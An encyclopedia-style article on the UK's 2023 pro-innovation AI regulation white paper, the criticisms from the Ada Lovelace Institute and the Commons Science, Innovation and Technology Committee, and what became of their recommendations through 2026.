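# Criticism of the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute and Parliament

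## What the 2023 white paper proposed

On 29 March 2023 the British government presented Parliament with its plan for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and workplace safety, would apply five common principles to AI in their own fields, and the government would not introduce a new law at first. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a long critique in July, and a House of Commons committee published another in August. Other critics objected that ministers had paid too little attention to the most powerful AI models and the catastrophes they might cause. Much of the argument was about what ministers had postponed and whether they would ever do it.

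A white paper is a document in which a British government sets out a policy, often before it drafts a bill, and usually invites comments. It has no legal force. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then under Michelle Donelan, and its Office for Artificial Intelligence, which collected the comments. The Office later became part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate, according to the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page. Rishi Sunak had created DSIT in 2023. A new prime minister abolished it in July 2026, as Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. Responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet.

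The policy predated the department. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, trace it to 2018, when the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that a blanket AI law would be inappropriate and that sector regulators were best placed to act. Some regulators acted on this, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law and produced a guide to auditing AI. The equality regulator published nothing on AI between 2018 and 2021. In September 2021 ministers launched a ten-year National AI Strategy, in which they asked whether the sector-by-sector approach was still right and deferred the answer to a future white paper.

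A policy paper of July 2022 proposed six principles for regulators to apply flexibly, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). More than 130 organisations and individuals commented. The government reported that they mostly liked the approach, but that many wanted stronger coordination between regulators and some doubted that anyone could enforce principles with no basis in law. Ministers then merged the safety principle with the one on security and robustness, leaving five. They also promised more central coordination and raised the possibility of a legal duty on regulators.

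### How the scheme was meant to work

DSIT described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than giving it a legal definition. Adaptive systems infer patterns from training data and may learn to draw inferences their programmers never envisaged. Autonomous systems can make decisions without a person's ongoing control. Each regulator could turn this description into a definition for its own field.

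The government would then issue the five principles, which build on principles already agreed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Principle | What it means for people who build or use AI | What regulators might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Systems work reliably and securely throughout their life, and someone keeps assessing the risks | Call for regular testing or due diligence |
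| Transparency and explainability | People can learn when, how and why an organisation uses AI, and get an explanation in proportion to the risk | Ask for product labels, or for information about training data |
| Fairness | Systems do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes | Describe what fairness means in their sector, jointly where remits overlap |
| Accountability and governance | Clear lines of responsibility run through the whole supply chain | Ask for documentation, impact assessments or audits |
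| Contestability and redress | People can, where appropriate, contest a harmful decision or outcome | Explain the existing routes for complaint |

The UK government said its initial approach would create no new rights or routes to redress, so in practice the principle of contestability and redress meant only directing people more clearly to the routes they already had.

Each regulator would interpret the white paper's principles for its own sector, deciding which mattered and how much. It would then issue guidance, preferably together with other regulators where their remits overlapped. Regulators would use their existing powers, since the government did not plan to extend any regulator's remit. The government knew that some regulators were much better prepared than others. Its own research had found that many lacked technical expertise in AI or the capacity to work across several legal regimes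 at once, and it raised the idea of a shared pool of experts.

Government itself would support the scheme through seven central functions: monitoring and evaluating the scheme as a whole, helping regulators apply the principles consistently, assessing risks across the economy and keeping a register of them, scanning for new developments, helping innovators navigate the rules, informing businesses and the public, and keeping British practice compatible with rules abroad. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary body of four regulators, already did some coordination, but ministers did not think it was equipped to perform all seven functions. Government would therefore perform them at first and consider an independent body later.

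The white paper proposed a feedback loop. Regulators would apply the principles, while the central team gathered evidence on how well this was working and advised ministers on any conflicts or gaps. Ministers could then change the principles, a regulator's remit or, ultimately, the law. The loop is weakest for risks that no regulator is responsible for. DSIT accepted that some AI risks fall between existing remits, and Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, asked why the government had not closed the gaps it could already see. He thought the problem was worst in the public sector, much of which has no regulator of its own, or only one with a narrow mandate.

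DSIT's worked example was a fictional company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, which wants to use an algorithm to set premiums. Data protection law, equality law, consumer law and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 may all apply to it, and it has delayed its product because it cannot tell what compliance requires. Under the scheme, the ICO, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, could write joint guidance on what the principles and existing laws mean for insurance pricing. The company might also get template risk assessments and a list of technical standards for reducing bias, and could then launch with some confidence.

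If the algorithm charged more in postcodes where most people belong to one ethnic group, the insurer would need data on its customers' ethnicity to find out whether its prices discriminate. Data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive information. DSIT acknowledged that principles could conflict in this way, and left regulators to weigh them using their own judgement. If the ICO and the EHRC weighed them differently, the central team would try to resolve the difference with them, but would have no new power to settle it. A customer who thought the premium discriminatory would complain or sue, as before. The scheme therefore offers the insurer clarity only if three regulators find the time to write guidance, which nobody can require them to do.

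### Why ministers wanted it this way

The white paper's central idea was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot that handles customer requests for an online clothes shop carries little risk, but similar software used in medical diagnosis may be very risky. Ministers also did not want to label whole sectors as dangerous. They pointed out that even in critical infrastructure, some AI only looks for superficial scratches on machinery. The white paper argued that a regulator who knows the sector can tell these cases apart, and can also weigh what would be lost by not using AI where it would help. A new AI regulator, it said, would add "complexity and confusion" and get in the way of existing expert regulators.

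Ministers were also concerned about the burden on business. Companies had complained of a patchwork of overlapping rules, and small companies have few staff to read them. In 2019, 98.8% of businesses in the digital sector employed fewer than 50 people. Ministers also expected clearer rules to win public trust, which would in turn speed up the adoption of AI. Finally, they wanted a scheme they could change quickly. They feared that rigid definitions would go out of date, and they relied on a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who had warned against regulating too early. Sanchez-Graells thought the review was one-sided because it reported industry's fear of early regulation but gave no weight to the fear of regulating too late.

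The argument from context is the strongest of these, and academics who disliked other parts of the plan accepted it. Roberts and colleagues called the sector-led approach pragmatic and cited live facial recognition, where the College of Policing had written national guidance for police forces in England and Wales without waiting for a new statute. But they cautioned that guidance protects people only as well as the primary legislation underlying it.

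The argument about the patchwork is harder to accept. If the problem is that too many laws apply to one product, adding five principles does not remove any of them. *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper* (Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2023), a consultation reply by five legal academics including Sanchez-Graells, predicted that the plan would bring more fragmentation and uncertainty and leave the patchwork in place. Good joint guidance might still help a firm navigate these laws, and that seems to be what ministers had in mind.

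### The duty that might never come

Some regulators had told DSIT that they lacked a statutory basis even for considering the principles. In response, paragraph 12 of the white paper set out a possible new duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. The government expected to introduce the duty after an initial period and "when parliamentary time allows", a stock phrase that does not commit ministers to a date.

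The duty would have been light. A regulator would have had to show that it had taken each principle into account, but it could then have concluded that its sector needed no action. Sanchez-Graells objected that this falls well short of requiring regulators to make sure that the firms or public bodies they supervise comply. In the government's defence, a stricter duty would have taken away the regulators' discretion, which the whole design relied on.

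Paragraph 12 also stated that the government would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that the principles were working without a law. But the government had not yet decided how to judge whether they were working. It planned to publish proposals for the measurements, and for any thresholds that would trigger further intervention, between six and twelve months later, and the first evaluation report only after a year or more. In March 2023, therefore, nobody outside government could have said what evidence would lead it to introduce the duty or abandon it. The evaluation team would also, at least at first, sit inside the government whose policy it was evaluating.

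### What was left out, and the timetable

Under paragraph 34, the scheme did not cover access to data, access to computing power, sustainability, or the balance between the rights of content producers and those of AI developers who want to train on their work. Ministers called these issues important and said they were dealing with some of them elsewhere, for example through work on intellectual property that Vallance had recommended. They thought it too soon to change who is legally liable when something goes wrong in an AI supply chain, or to regulate foundation models (AI models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks). They left the central team to monitor existential risk.

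The timetable had three stages:

- Within six months, so by the end of September 2023, the government would finish its consultation, which closed on 21 June, and publish its response. It would also issue the principles to regulators with initial guidance, and publish a "roadmap" for setting up the central functions.
- Between six and twelve months, it would agree with partner organisations who would deliver the first central functions, encourage key regulators to publish their own guidance, and consult on how to measure success. Work would continue on a sandbox, a trial scheme in which businesses get regulators' help to bring AI products to market.
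- After a year or more, it would have a first version of every central function running, and would publish a draft risk register and the first evaluation. It would also decide whether a government team was still the right home for the central functions.

The first stage slipped. The consultation response appeared in February 2024, more than four months late.

### First reactions

Businesses mostly welcomed the white paper. The UK government's press release of the same day, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, carried endorsements from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Microsoft UK and Rolls-Royce. BCS, the professional body for computing, liked that the rules would be more flexible than those the European Union was proposing. The government chose these statements for its own announcement, so they are poor evidence of opinion in general. In one of them, the trade association techUK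 also told ministers that they must now build up regulators' capacity, expertise and coordination. In *Academy comments on new AI white paper*, the Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the five principles and similarly asked for investment in regulation in proportion to AI's value to the economy, which ministers had put at £3.7 billion.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted that investment, but he had a more fundamental objection. In the BBC's *UK rules out new AI regulator*, he said there were "significant gaps" because the proposals created no new legal obligations. In the same report, Simon Elliott, a partner at the law firm Dentons, called Britain "an outlier" while other countries were writing specific AI laws. Labour, then in opposition, criticised the pace. *Government sets out ‘adaptable’ approach to regulating fast-developing AI* (Wingate, 2023) quotes its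 spokeswoman Lucy Powell as saying that the rules would take months or years to have any effect, while chatbots were already part of everyday life.

By June the objections had become more specific. Thirty civil society groups signed Public Law Project's *Key principles for an alternative AI white paper* (2023), a joint statement concerned mainly with the state's own use of AI. They argued that the plan lacked adequate safeguards for people subject to automated decisions by public authorities. The Royal Statistical Society was milder in its *RSS response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology white paper* (2023). It judged government policy well-intentioned and broadly headed in the right direction, but noted that events had already overtaken parts of the white paper, then twelve weeks old. Sanchez-Graells, the bluntest of the early critics, wrote that ministers seemed to believe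 Britain could lead the world in regulating AI "without doing anything much at all".

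## The Ada Lovelace Institute's report on gaps, powers and delay

On 18 July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Regulating AI in the UK*, a report with 18 recommendations that expanded on Birtwistle's complaint in March about gaps in the white paper. His colleague Matt Davies wrote it, with contributions from Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that mainly supports social policy research, set up the institute in 2018 and funds it. The institute valued independence from corporate funding, and warned ministers that some civil society groups get most of their money from large companies and may not be impartial. But it also had links to industry and government, since the trade association techUK had helped to found it, and both DeepMind and the Office for Artificial Intelligence sent people to the roundtables behind the report.

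The institute thought the white paper's context-based system could become a model for other countries. It also welcomed the central functions, the money for a new Foundation Model Taskforce and the plan to host a global summit on AI safety. The institute's earlier report, *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021), had already urged the government to create a central function, give regulators more money and write statutory rules for AI that applied in every sector. In its 2023 report, the institute counted the statutory rules among the recommendations that ministers had since adopted. That was too generous, because the five principles had no statutory force, as the institute itself explained a few pages later.

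The Ada Lovelace Institute questioned whether the scheme would work and set three tests for it: coverage (whether the principles would apply across the whole economy), capability (whether regulators and others would have the powers and money to apply them) and urgency (whether this would happen soon enough).

### Coverage

The institute listed areas where the scheme would have no regulator to rely on, or too few. These were recruitment and employment, which nobody monitors comprehensively; education and policing, where oversight is uneven; the work of central government departments, such as paying benefits and detecting tax fraud; and unregulated businesses, such as shops. The law that applies to AI in all these areas is mostly general: the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which the ICO enforces, and the Equality Act 2010, which the EHRC enforces.

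To find out what this means for people harmed by AI, the institute commissioned the law firm AWO to examine three hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI system manages workplace shifts. In the second, a lender uses AI to analyse biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face or voice) as part of a mortgage application. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions runs a chatbot built on a foundation model to advise people claiming benefits. AWO asked the same five questions about each case.

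| | Worker | Mortgage applicant | Benefits claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation meet legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm by enforcing them? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

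Data protection and equality law cover both the mortgage applicant and the worker, but the applicant is better protected because the lender also answers to a financial regulator and an ombudsman. The lender must follow the FCA's rules, and AWO thought that these and the other legal requirements together might forbid the tool as described. The FCA supervises a single sector, has strong enforcement powers, and can be alerted to problems through "super-complaints". An applicant who has lost out can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes for free.

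The worker has to hope that the ICO or the EHRC will act, though both cover the whole economy with limited powers, staff and information. Otherwise they must sue over a breach of data protection law or go to an employment tribunal. The tribunal can help someone who has suffered discrimination on a ground such as race or sex, or an employee who has lost their job, but it offers little to someone whose only complaint is that software gives them worse shifts.

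Almost nothing stops the department from launching a bad chatbot, because the official guidance is not binding and nobody monitors compliance. A benefits claimant can complain fairly easily afterwards, by appealing against a benefits decision or by using the department's own complaints scheme and then going to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. But the scheme may not cover all the losses caused by bad advice.

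AWO partly blamed the regulators. It wrote that the ICO and the EHRC "have not always made full use of the powers they have." A new duty or a bigger budget would not necessarily change that.

The comparison partly supports the government, since regulation by sector seems to work tolerably well where a sector has a strong regulator and an ombudsman. It also suggests that the most common problem is finding out about the harm at all, which AWO rated no better than "low to medium" in any of the cases. Even the mortgage applicant, who had the best rights of the three, would struggle to learn that the algorithm had treated them unfairly, and could not complain without knowing this.

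The comparison rests on three invented cases, which cannot show how often such harms occur or how typical they are of their sectors. The grades are the judgement of lawyers working for a client that had already called for more regulation. AWO also assumed that ministers would carry out the white paper and that Parliament would pass the pending Data Protection and Digital Information Bill as drafted, which it never did. Still, the central contrast between the worker and the mortgage applicant does not depend much on these assumptions, because it comes from law and institutions that predate both the white paper and the bill.

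The institute made five recommendations on coverage:

- reconsider the parts of the data bill that would make AI less safe
- review existing rights and, where necessary, legislate for new ones
- publish a single statement of the rights people have when organisations use AI on them
- explore an AI ombudsman
- explain who would apply the principles where no regulator was responsible

The AI ombudsman was the most novel of these. It would give people a single place to complain, whether AI had affected them as citizens, consumers or workers. It would help to resolve complaints in sectors without a scheme of their own, and otherwise send people to the right regulator. It would also tell the government what kinds of harm were occurring. The institute pointed out that businesses were about to get a sandbox and an advice service run by several regulators, while the public would get nothing comparable.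 It proposed a pilot, which it thought would be fairly cheap.

An ombudsman would help people like the worker in AWO's analysis, but the proposal left open whether it could enforce its decisions. The Financial Ombudsman can order a firm to pay because an Act of Parliament gives it that power. A pilot without a statute could advise and mediate, but could not force an employer or a shop to do anything. An ombudsman would also do little for people who never discover that AI has harmed them.

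### Capability

Without a new law, the institute argued, a regulator might have to ignore any principle that seemed to conflict with its statutory duties. It therefore wanted the due-regard duty in law. (The summary of the report recommends this duty for "legislators", a slip for "regulators", as the main text has it.)

Like Sanchez-Graells, the institute thought that a duty alone would achieve little. It proposed that regulators report their progress to Parliament against specified indicators and publish data that outsiders could use to judge the whole scheme. When a regulator or the central team found a risk that existing rules handled badly, it would formally notify the government, which would have to respond, ideally in public. This would have left regulators their discretion while making it harder for ministers to conceal or ignore problems.

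Regulators can do little with a duty if they lack the power to act on it. To audit an AI system, a regulator may need to see its code, data and infrastructure, but not every regulator can compel an organisation to hand over information. Education regulators, for example, lack such powers. The institute asked the government to consider giving all regulators a common set of powers, including the power to act before harm occurs and to reach the companies that develop AI as well as those that use it.

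If the benefits chatbot gives bad advice because of a flaw in the underlying foundation model, correcting the department's product leaves the same flaw in every other product built on that model. The institute argued that most regulators are equipped to look at technology only when someone sells or uses it, so responsibility tends to fall on the user, who may be unable to fix the problem. But if a dozen regulators could all demand information from the same few developers, the proposed powers might worsen the overlap that ministers complained of. The institute doubted that a single small regulator could stand up to companies as large as Google, Microsoft and Meta. It asked ministers only to "explore" the powers, and did not say who would use them first.

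The Institute had a similar worry about legal liability. Large developers can use contracts to pass legal and financial risk to smaller customers, and Britain's AI companies tend to be among those customers. Clearer rules would put liability on whichever company is best placed to prevent the harm. They might therefore favour British business, which would probably have appealed to ministers.

The institute compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines, road and rail, and put annual spending on regulation in those sectors at tens of millions of pounds or more. It argued that AI would need similar funding, whether one body regulated it or many. The comparison gives a sense of scale but is not a costing, and the institute did not estimate what the ICO or the EHRC would need.

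The remaining recommendations on capability concerned people outside government. Trade unions, consumer groups and charities hear about harms early, but many cannot afford to take part in consultations, so the institute wanted the government to fund their participation. It also supported technical standards and independent checks on AI systems, which ministers were already promoting, but warned ministers not to rely too heavily on the young market for these checks.

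### Urgency

The white paper's timetable would have put a first version of the whole scheme in place by about mid-2024. The institute considered this pace reasonable for an ordinary technology. But companies were already building foundation models into search engines, office software and language-learning apps, and a fault in one model can reappear in every product that uses it. Bad practices would be harder to undo once established.

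The Institute asked the government to set aside parliamentary time for a law on foundation models, and meanwhile to find out what was stopping regulators from enforcing existing data protection, equality and copyright law against these models. It also wanted a summit that included more than governments and big companies, and public investment in useful AI that the market was neglecting. It did not want Britain to build a rival to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, because it thought this would be poor value for money.

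Mandatory reporting was the most concrete proposal in this part. Developers would notify the government when they began to train a large new model and share information about their training data, supply chains and internal audit results. The requirement would cover all powerful foundation models available in Britain rather than only "frontier" models, because the institute thought "frontier" was too hard to define and too likely to shift. It could begin with voluntary agreements or contracts and become law later, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised the government early or priority access to their models. The institute cited a survey in which 96% of 51 experts, some from AI companies, agreed that AI laboratories should report safety incidents and near misses to the state.

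### What the public wanted

The institute also claimed public support, citing *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a survey of more than 4,000 adults in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute. When asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 62% of respondents chose laws and regulations and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human. An independent regulator was the most popular choice for making sure that people use AI safely, with 41%. However, 43% of those aged 18 to 24 chose the companies that develop AI, compared with 17% of people over 55.

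The survey took place in November 2022, before the white paper appeared, so it could not measure public opinion of the plan. Someone who said that laws would make them more comfortable did not necessarily prefer a new AI statute to better use of existing laws.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) repeated the survey with 3,513 people in October and November 2024. This time 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Asked who should be responsible for safety, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing AI; people could evidently choose both. 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just companies, could stop the use of a harmful product. Both surveys show a clear preference for rules, but the size of the increase is less certain. The institute cautions that the two samples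 differ, partly because the later one included Northern Ireland, and treats the changes as indicative.

A later poll found 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. This does not show a rise from 58%, because the earlier poll asked people who should be most responsible for safety.

### The government's answer and the data bill

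In July 2023, a DSIT spokesman quoted in Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues* repeated that the white paper was proportionate and adaptable. He denied that the data bill would weaken people's protection against automated decisions, saying they would still receive information about such decisions and could challenge them and have them corrected where appropriate. He did not address the ombudsman, the duty on regulators or funding.

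The disagreement about the bill was partly about what counts as protection. With a few exceptions, Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited organisations from making purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The bill would have permitted many more of these decisions, as long as the organisation provided safeguards. DSIT could therefore truthfully say that the safeguards would survive, even though the institute was right that the prohibition would not. Davies told *The Standard* that the burden of proof would move from the organisation to the individual. That overstates the legal change, because the organisation would still have to provide the safeguards, but he had a point in practice. Unlike a ban, a right to contest a decision helps only people who notice it, and AWO had found that noticing was the main difficulty.

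The bill fell in May 2024, when Sunak called a general election and Parliament ran out of time to pass it. Labour won and introduced a replacement, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. The Act keeps the bill's main change on automated decisions, which allows an organisation to make a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must inform the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and give them a way to get human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Biometric data gets this protection only when an organisation uses it to identify a person, so the stricter limits might not cover AWO's mortgage applicant.

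The Act did leave out the earlier bill's broad cuts to record-keeping and impact assessments, which the institute had also criticised. The institute therefore got roughly half of its first recommendation, after a change of government. AWO's assumption about the bill proved wrong, but the rules on automated decisions ended up close to those it had assumed.

### What became of the recommendations

By December 2026 ministers had adopted none of the recommendations that needed a new AI law. The duty on regulators was still only an idea. Parallel Parliament (2026), which reproduces parliamentary debates, quotes a speaker in June 2026 who supported a fairly short law to create one. Regulators had no common powers over developers, and developers had no general legal duty to report to the government on their models. Liability was still unsettled, and the legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence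 2026 Comparisons* (2026) discusses how negligence and a 1987 consumer protection statute might apply to AI. Nobody had set up an AI ombudsman, even as a pilot.

The institute had more success where the government could act without Parliament. The taskforce it had welcomed became a permanent body that tests advanced models, much as the institute had suggested. Regulators received some extra money in 2024, though far less than nuclear safety or aviation regulation receives. The institute had also wanted regulators and ministers to examine copyright. The 2025 Act requires the government to report on the use of protected works in AI development, but *AI regulation in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that it does not require ministers to legislate.

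A broader law seemed likely for a while. In July 2024 the new government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) welcomed this and asked for a bill as soon as practicable. The institute later suggested that a draft could appear by April or May 2026 if a consultation began in late October, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*. But in early December 2025 the technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future, Hersey (2025) reported in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*. The government's programme for 2026 also contained no AI bill, according to SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026).

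The institute went back to AWO with four new hypothetical cases, this time about AI assistants: one offers emotional support, one manages a person's spending and investments, one gives legal advice, and one is a companion that gradually shifts its user's politics. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, reports significant legal gaps in all four. An assistant sold for "wellbeing" can avoid the rules on medical devices, which apply only to products with a medical purpose. A user who wants to sue can obtain general information about how a company processes their data, but not an account of what the assistant did in their case. Courts have also not yet settled what standard of care a developer owes. Hypothetical cases have the same limits here as in 2023, but the analysis again found that harm was difficult to discover and prove, even though the product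 was quite different.

Smakman, a researcher at the institute, concluded that the government was wrong to believe that existing regulation covered AI. In *Great (public) expectations* (2025), her colleague Imogen Parker went further than the 2023 report. She argued that AI should be "safe before sale", which would put the main burden on developers before any harm occurred.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, 2026). According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government now intends to seek common international safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027 before it introduces an AI law at home. The institute argued for the opposite order in 2023 because it thought international agreements were unlikely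 to make AI safer without strong domestic rules behind them.

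## The Commons committee's twelve challenges and its call for a bill

Six weeks after the Ada Lovelace Institute's report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made some of the same complaints in an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (31 August 2023). The committee welcomed the white paper as a first effort but warned that it already risked falling behind the technology, and called for a bill that November.

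A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, and this one examines the policy, spending and administration of DSIT. It can send for documents and summon witnesses, but it cannot compel members of Parliament to attend, so ministers do so by convention. It cannot make the government take its advice either, but by convention the government replies in writing within two months, so ministers who reject a recommendation have to give a reason in public. Ministers could not easily dismiss this report as opposition politics, because six of the committee's eleven members, including the chair, Greg Clark, belonged to the governing Conservative party, and the minutes record no vote against any part of it.

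The committee launched its inquiry on 20 October 2022 and received more than 100 written submissions. The deadline was 25 November, according to the committee's inquiry page, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. This was five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT and four months before the white paper. A few submissions came in later, but most of the written evidence was submitted before the white paper appeared and so cannot be criticism of it. Of the 24 witnesses who gave oral evidence, twelve spoke before the white paper appeared, four spoke about education on the day itself, and only eight spoke afterwards. One of those eight was Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, whom the committee quoted repeatedly, so the committee's agreement with the institute is not entirely independent.

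### The twelve challenges

The committee set out twelve challenges that any system of AI governance would have to meet, and asked the government to address them all. The committee offered provisional answers in its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

| Challenge | The problem, as the committee saw it in 2023 | Its provisional answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can introduce or perpetuate unacceptable biases | Test systems independently before use, and publish figures on bias |
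| Privacy | AI can identify people and use their information in ways the public does not want | Regulators should publish detailed guidance and punish breaches |
| Misrepresentation | People can use AI to fake someone's words or actions | Hold to account those who make fakes and those who let them spread |
| Access to data | Few organisations hold the very large datasets that powerful AI needs | Open anonymised public data to start-ups, perhaps through a national data bank |
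| Access to compute | Few organisations can afford enough computing power | Explain how researchers and start-ups will get to use public supercomputers |
| Black box | Some models cannot explain their results | Accept this in some cases, and check the outputs instead |
| Open source | Open code may help innovation; closed code may make harms easier to control | Aim for a competitive market, whether the code is open or closed |
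| Intellectual property and copyright | Some AI makes use of other people's content | Broker a licensing framework |
| Liability | It is unclear whether developers or providers answer for harm that others do with AI | Government and regulators should help settle this, as well as the courts |
| Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Rely mainly on education |
| International coordination | AI is global, so its governance must be too | Cooperate, without expecting a single global regime |
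| Existential | Some people think AI is a major threat to human life | Keep the risk in view, but concentrate on present harms |

The list is much wider than the white paper. Paragraph 34 had left out data access, computing power and copyright, among other matters, and ministers had also postponed any change to liability. The committee was therefore asking the government partly to widen its scheme and partly to account for work under way elsewhere. Ministers had a reasonable answer on computing power, since they had already announced a new supercomputer and a separate computing resource for AI research.

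The government had proposed to let developers mine copyrighted text and data for any purpose, but withdrew the idea in February 2023 after the creative industries objected. A libraries' group complained that the withdrawal would stop Britain from benefiting fully from AI. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, head of the trade body UK Music, told the committee that he had no evidence of AI companies seeking licences to train on music. Officials were working on a voluntary code meant to satisfy both sides, and ministers said they might legislate if it failed.

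The evidence on privacy covered live facial recognition, in which software measures each face that a camera picks up and compares the measurements with those of faces on a police watchlist. The software reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold that the operator can set. Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police told the committee that the force had used the system six times so far in 2023, including at the King's coronation, with four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests.

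The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had tested the software. Tony Mansfield, a scientist there, said the system began to show a bias against black men and women at low thresholds, but he believed the police had been using higher ones. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said that at thresholds below 0.6, the rate of false matches differed significantly between black and non-black people. It said it had seen documents showing that the Metropolitan Police frequently operated below that level and had gone as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018.

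Both accounts could be true if the police had since raised the threshold. Four alerts are far too few to show how accurate the system is, and the committee did not report how many faces the cameras had scanned. It matters more for the white paper that the system's fairness depended on a threshold that the police themselves could change. Roberts and colleagues had cited national police guidance on facial recognition as a success for regulation without a new statute. Birtwistle told the committee that, without a comprehensive framework, nobody could guarantee that police systems would meet reasonable standards of accuracy.

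Witnesses also disagreed about "black box" models, whose reasoning nobody can fully explain. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, called it "a counsel of despair" to suppose that all future systems must be black boxes, and wanted society to demand more openness. A group of doctors and researchers in Birmingham pointed out that other parts of medicine are fairly opaque too, and thought that a safe and effective tool should not have to be explainable. By 2024 the committee had moved towards the Birmingham view. That view is in some tension with the white paper's principle of transparency and explainability, although DSIT had asked only for explanations in proportion to the risk.

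### The argument for a bill in November 2023

The committee accepted the white paper's basic design of starting with existing regulators, because new ones take time to set up and many existing ones were already working on AI. But it thought that the twelve challenges might need stronger central coordination than ministers had planned. It also asked for a "gap analysis", a review of whether each regulator had the money, staff and legal powers to apply the principles.

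The committee most urgently wanted the government to include a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech of November 2023, which would set out its planned laws for the last session before a general election. If the bill missed that session, the committee thought a law unlikely before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper, because a new government would need time to prepare and pass its own. By then the European Union would probably have its AI Act. Companies that sell in several markets often build their products to meet the rules of the strictest large market, a tendency known as the "Brussels effect", so a later British law might change very little. The committee feared that Europe's rules would become the default even if Britain could have written better ones.

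The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, regulates "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and leaves most others alone. A company that makes software for sifting job applications has to manage its risks, use good data, keep logs and documents, and provide for human oversight. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the white paper, the same company would have no new duties and would be subject only to existing law and perhaps some guidance.

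This comparison exposes a weakness in the committee's case. The only content the committee named for its bill was the due-regard duty, which would have applied only to regulators, so a software company could not have followed it as an alternative to the European rules. The duty would also have done nothing about computing power, copyright or jobs. The committee was right that ministers were running out of time, but it does not follow that such a narrow bill would have kept Europe's rules from becoming the default.

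The committee also overstated the duty by calling it a "commitment", since paragraph 12 of the white paper had made it conditional. In the committee's defence, ministers had not yet decided how to judge whether the condition was met.

Some industry witnesses preferred the British approach to the European one. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK called the EU's proposal "a model of how not to do it", and Katherine Holden of techUK criticised its fixed list of high-risk uses. Jen Gennai of Google favoured a system built on principles. All three testified in January or February 2023, before the white paper was published, so they were supporting the general direction of British policy and not the paper itself, although the committee quoted Milward and Gennai when discussing it. Their employers or members also stood to bear the cost of stricter rules. Preferring principles to the AI Act is also consistent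 with wanting regulators to have a legal duty to consider those principles.

### The government's reply

The King's Speech contained no AI bill. Nine days later, on 16 November, the government replied to the committee, which published the reply as its *First Special Report* (2023). According to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the government agreed with all twelve challenges and listed what it was already doing about them, including a new central team to monitor AI risks. But it did not want to rush to legislate before learning more about what AI models could do and how dangerous they were. Another law firm, Bristows, remarked in its *AI Governance Update* that much of the reply repeated earlier announcements.

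Clark pursued the point when Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, appeared before the committee on 13 December. The transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), records him asking how a one-clause bill on the due-regard duty could stifle innovation. Donelan replied that regulators had to obey the law anyway and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on only that aspect of AI. Clark pointed out that the white paper had proposed this narrow duty. Donelan answered that the paper contained no promise to introduce the duty within that Parliament, or on its own.

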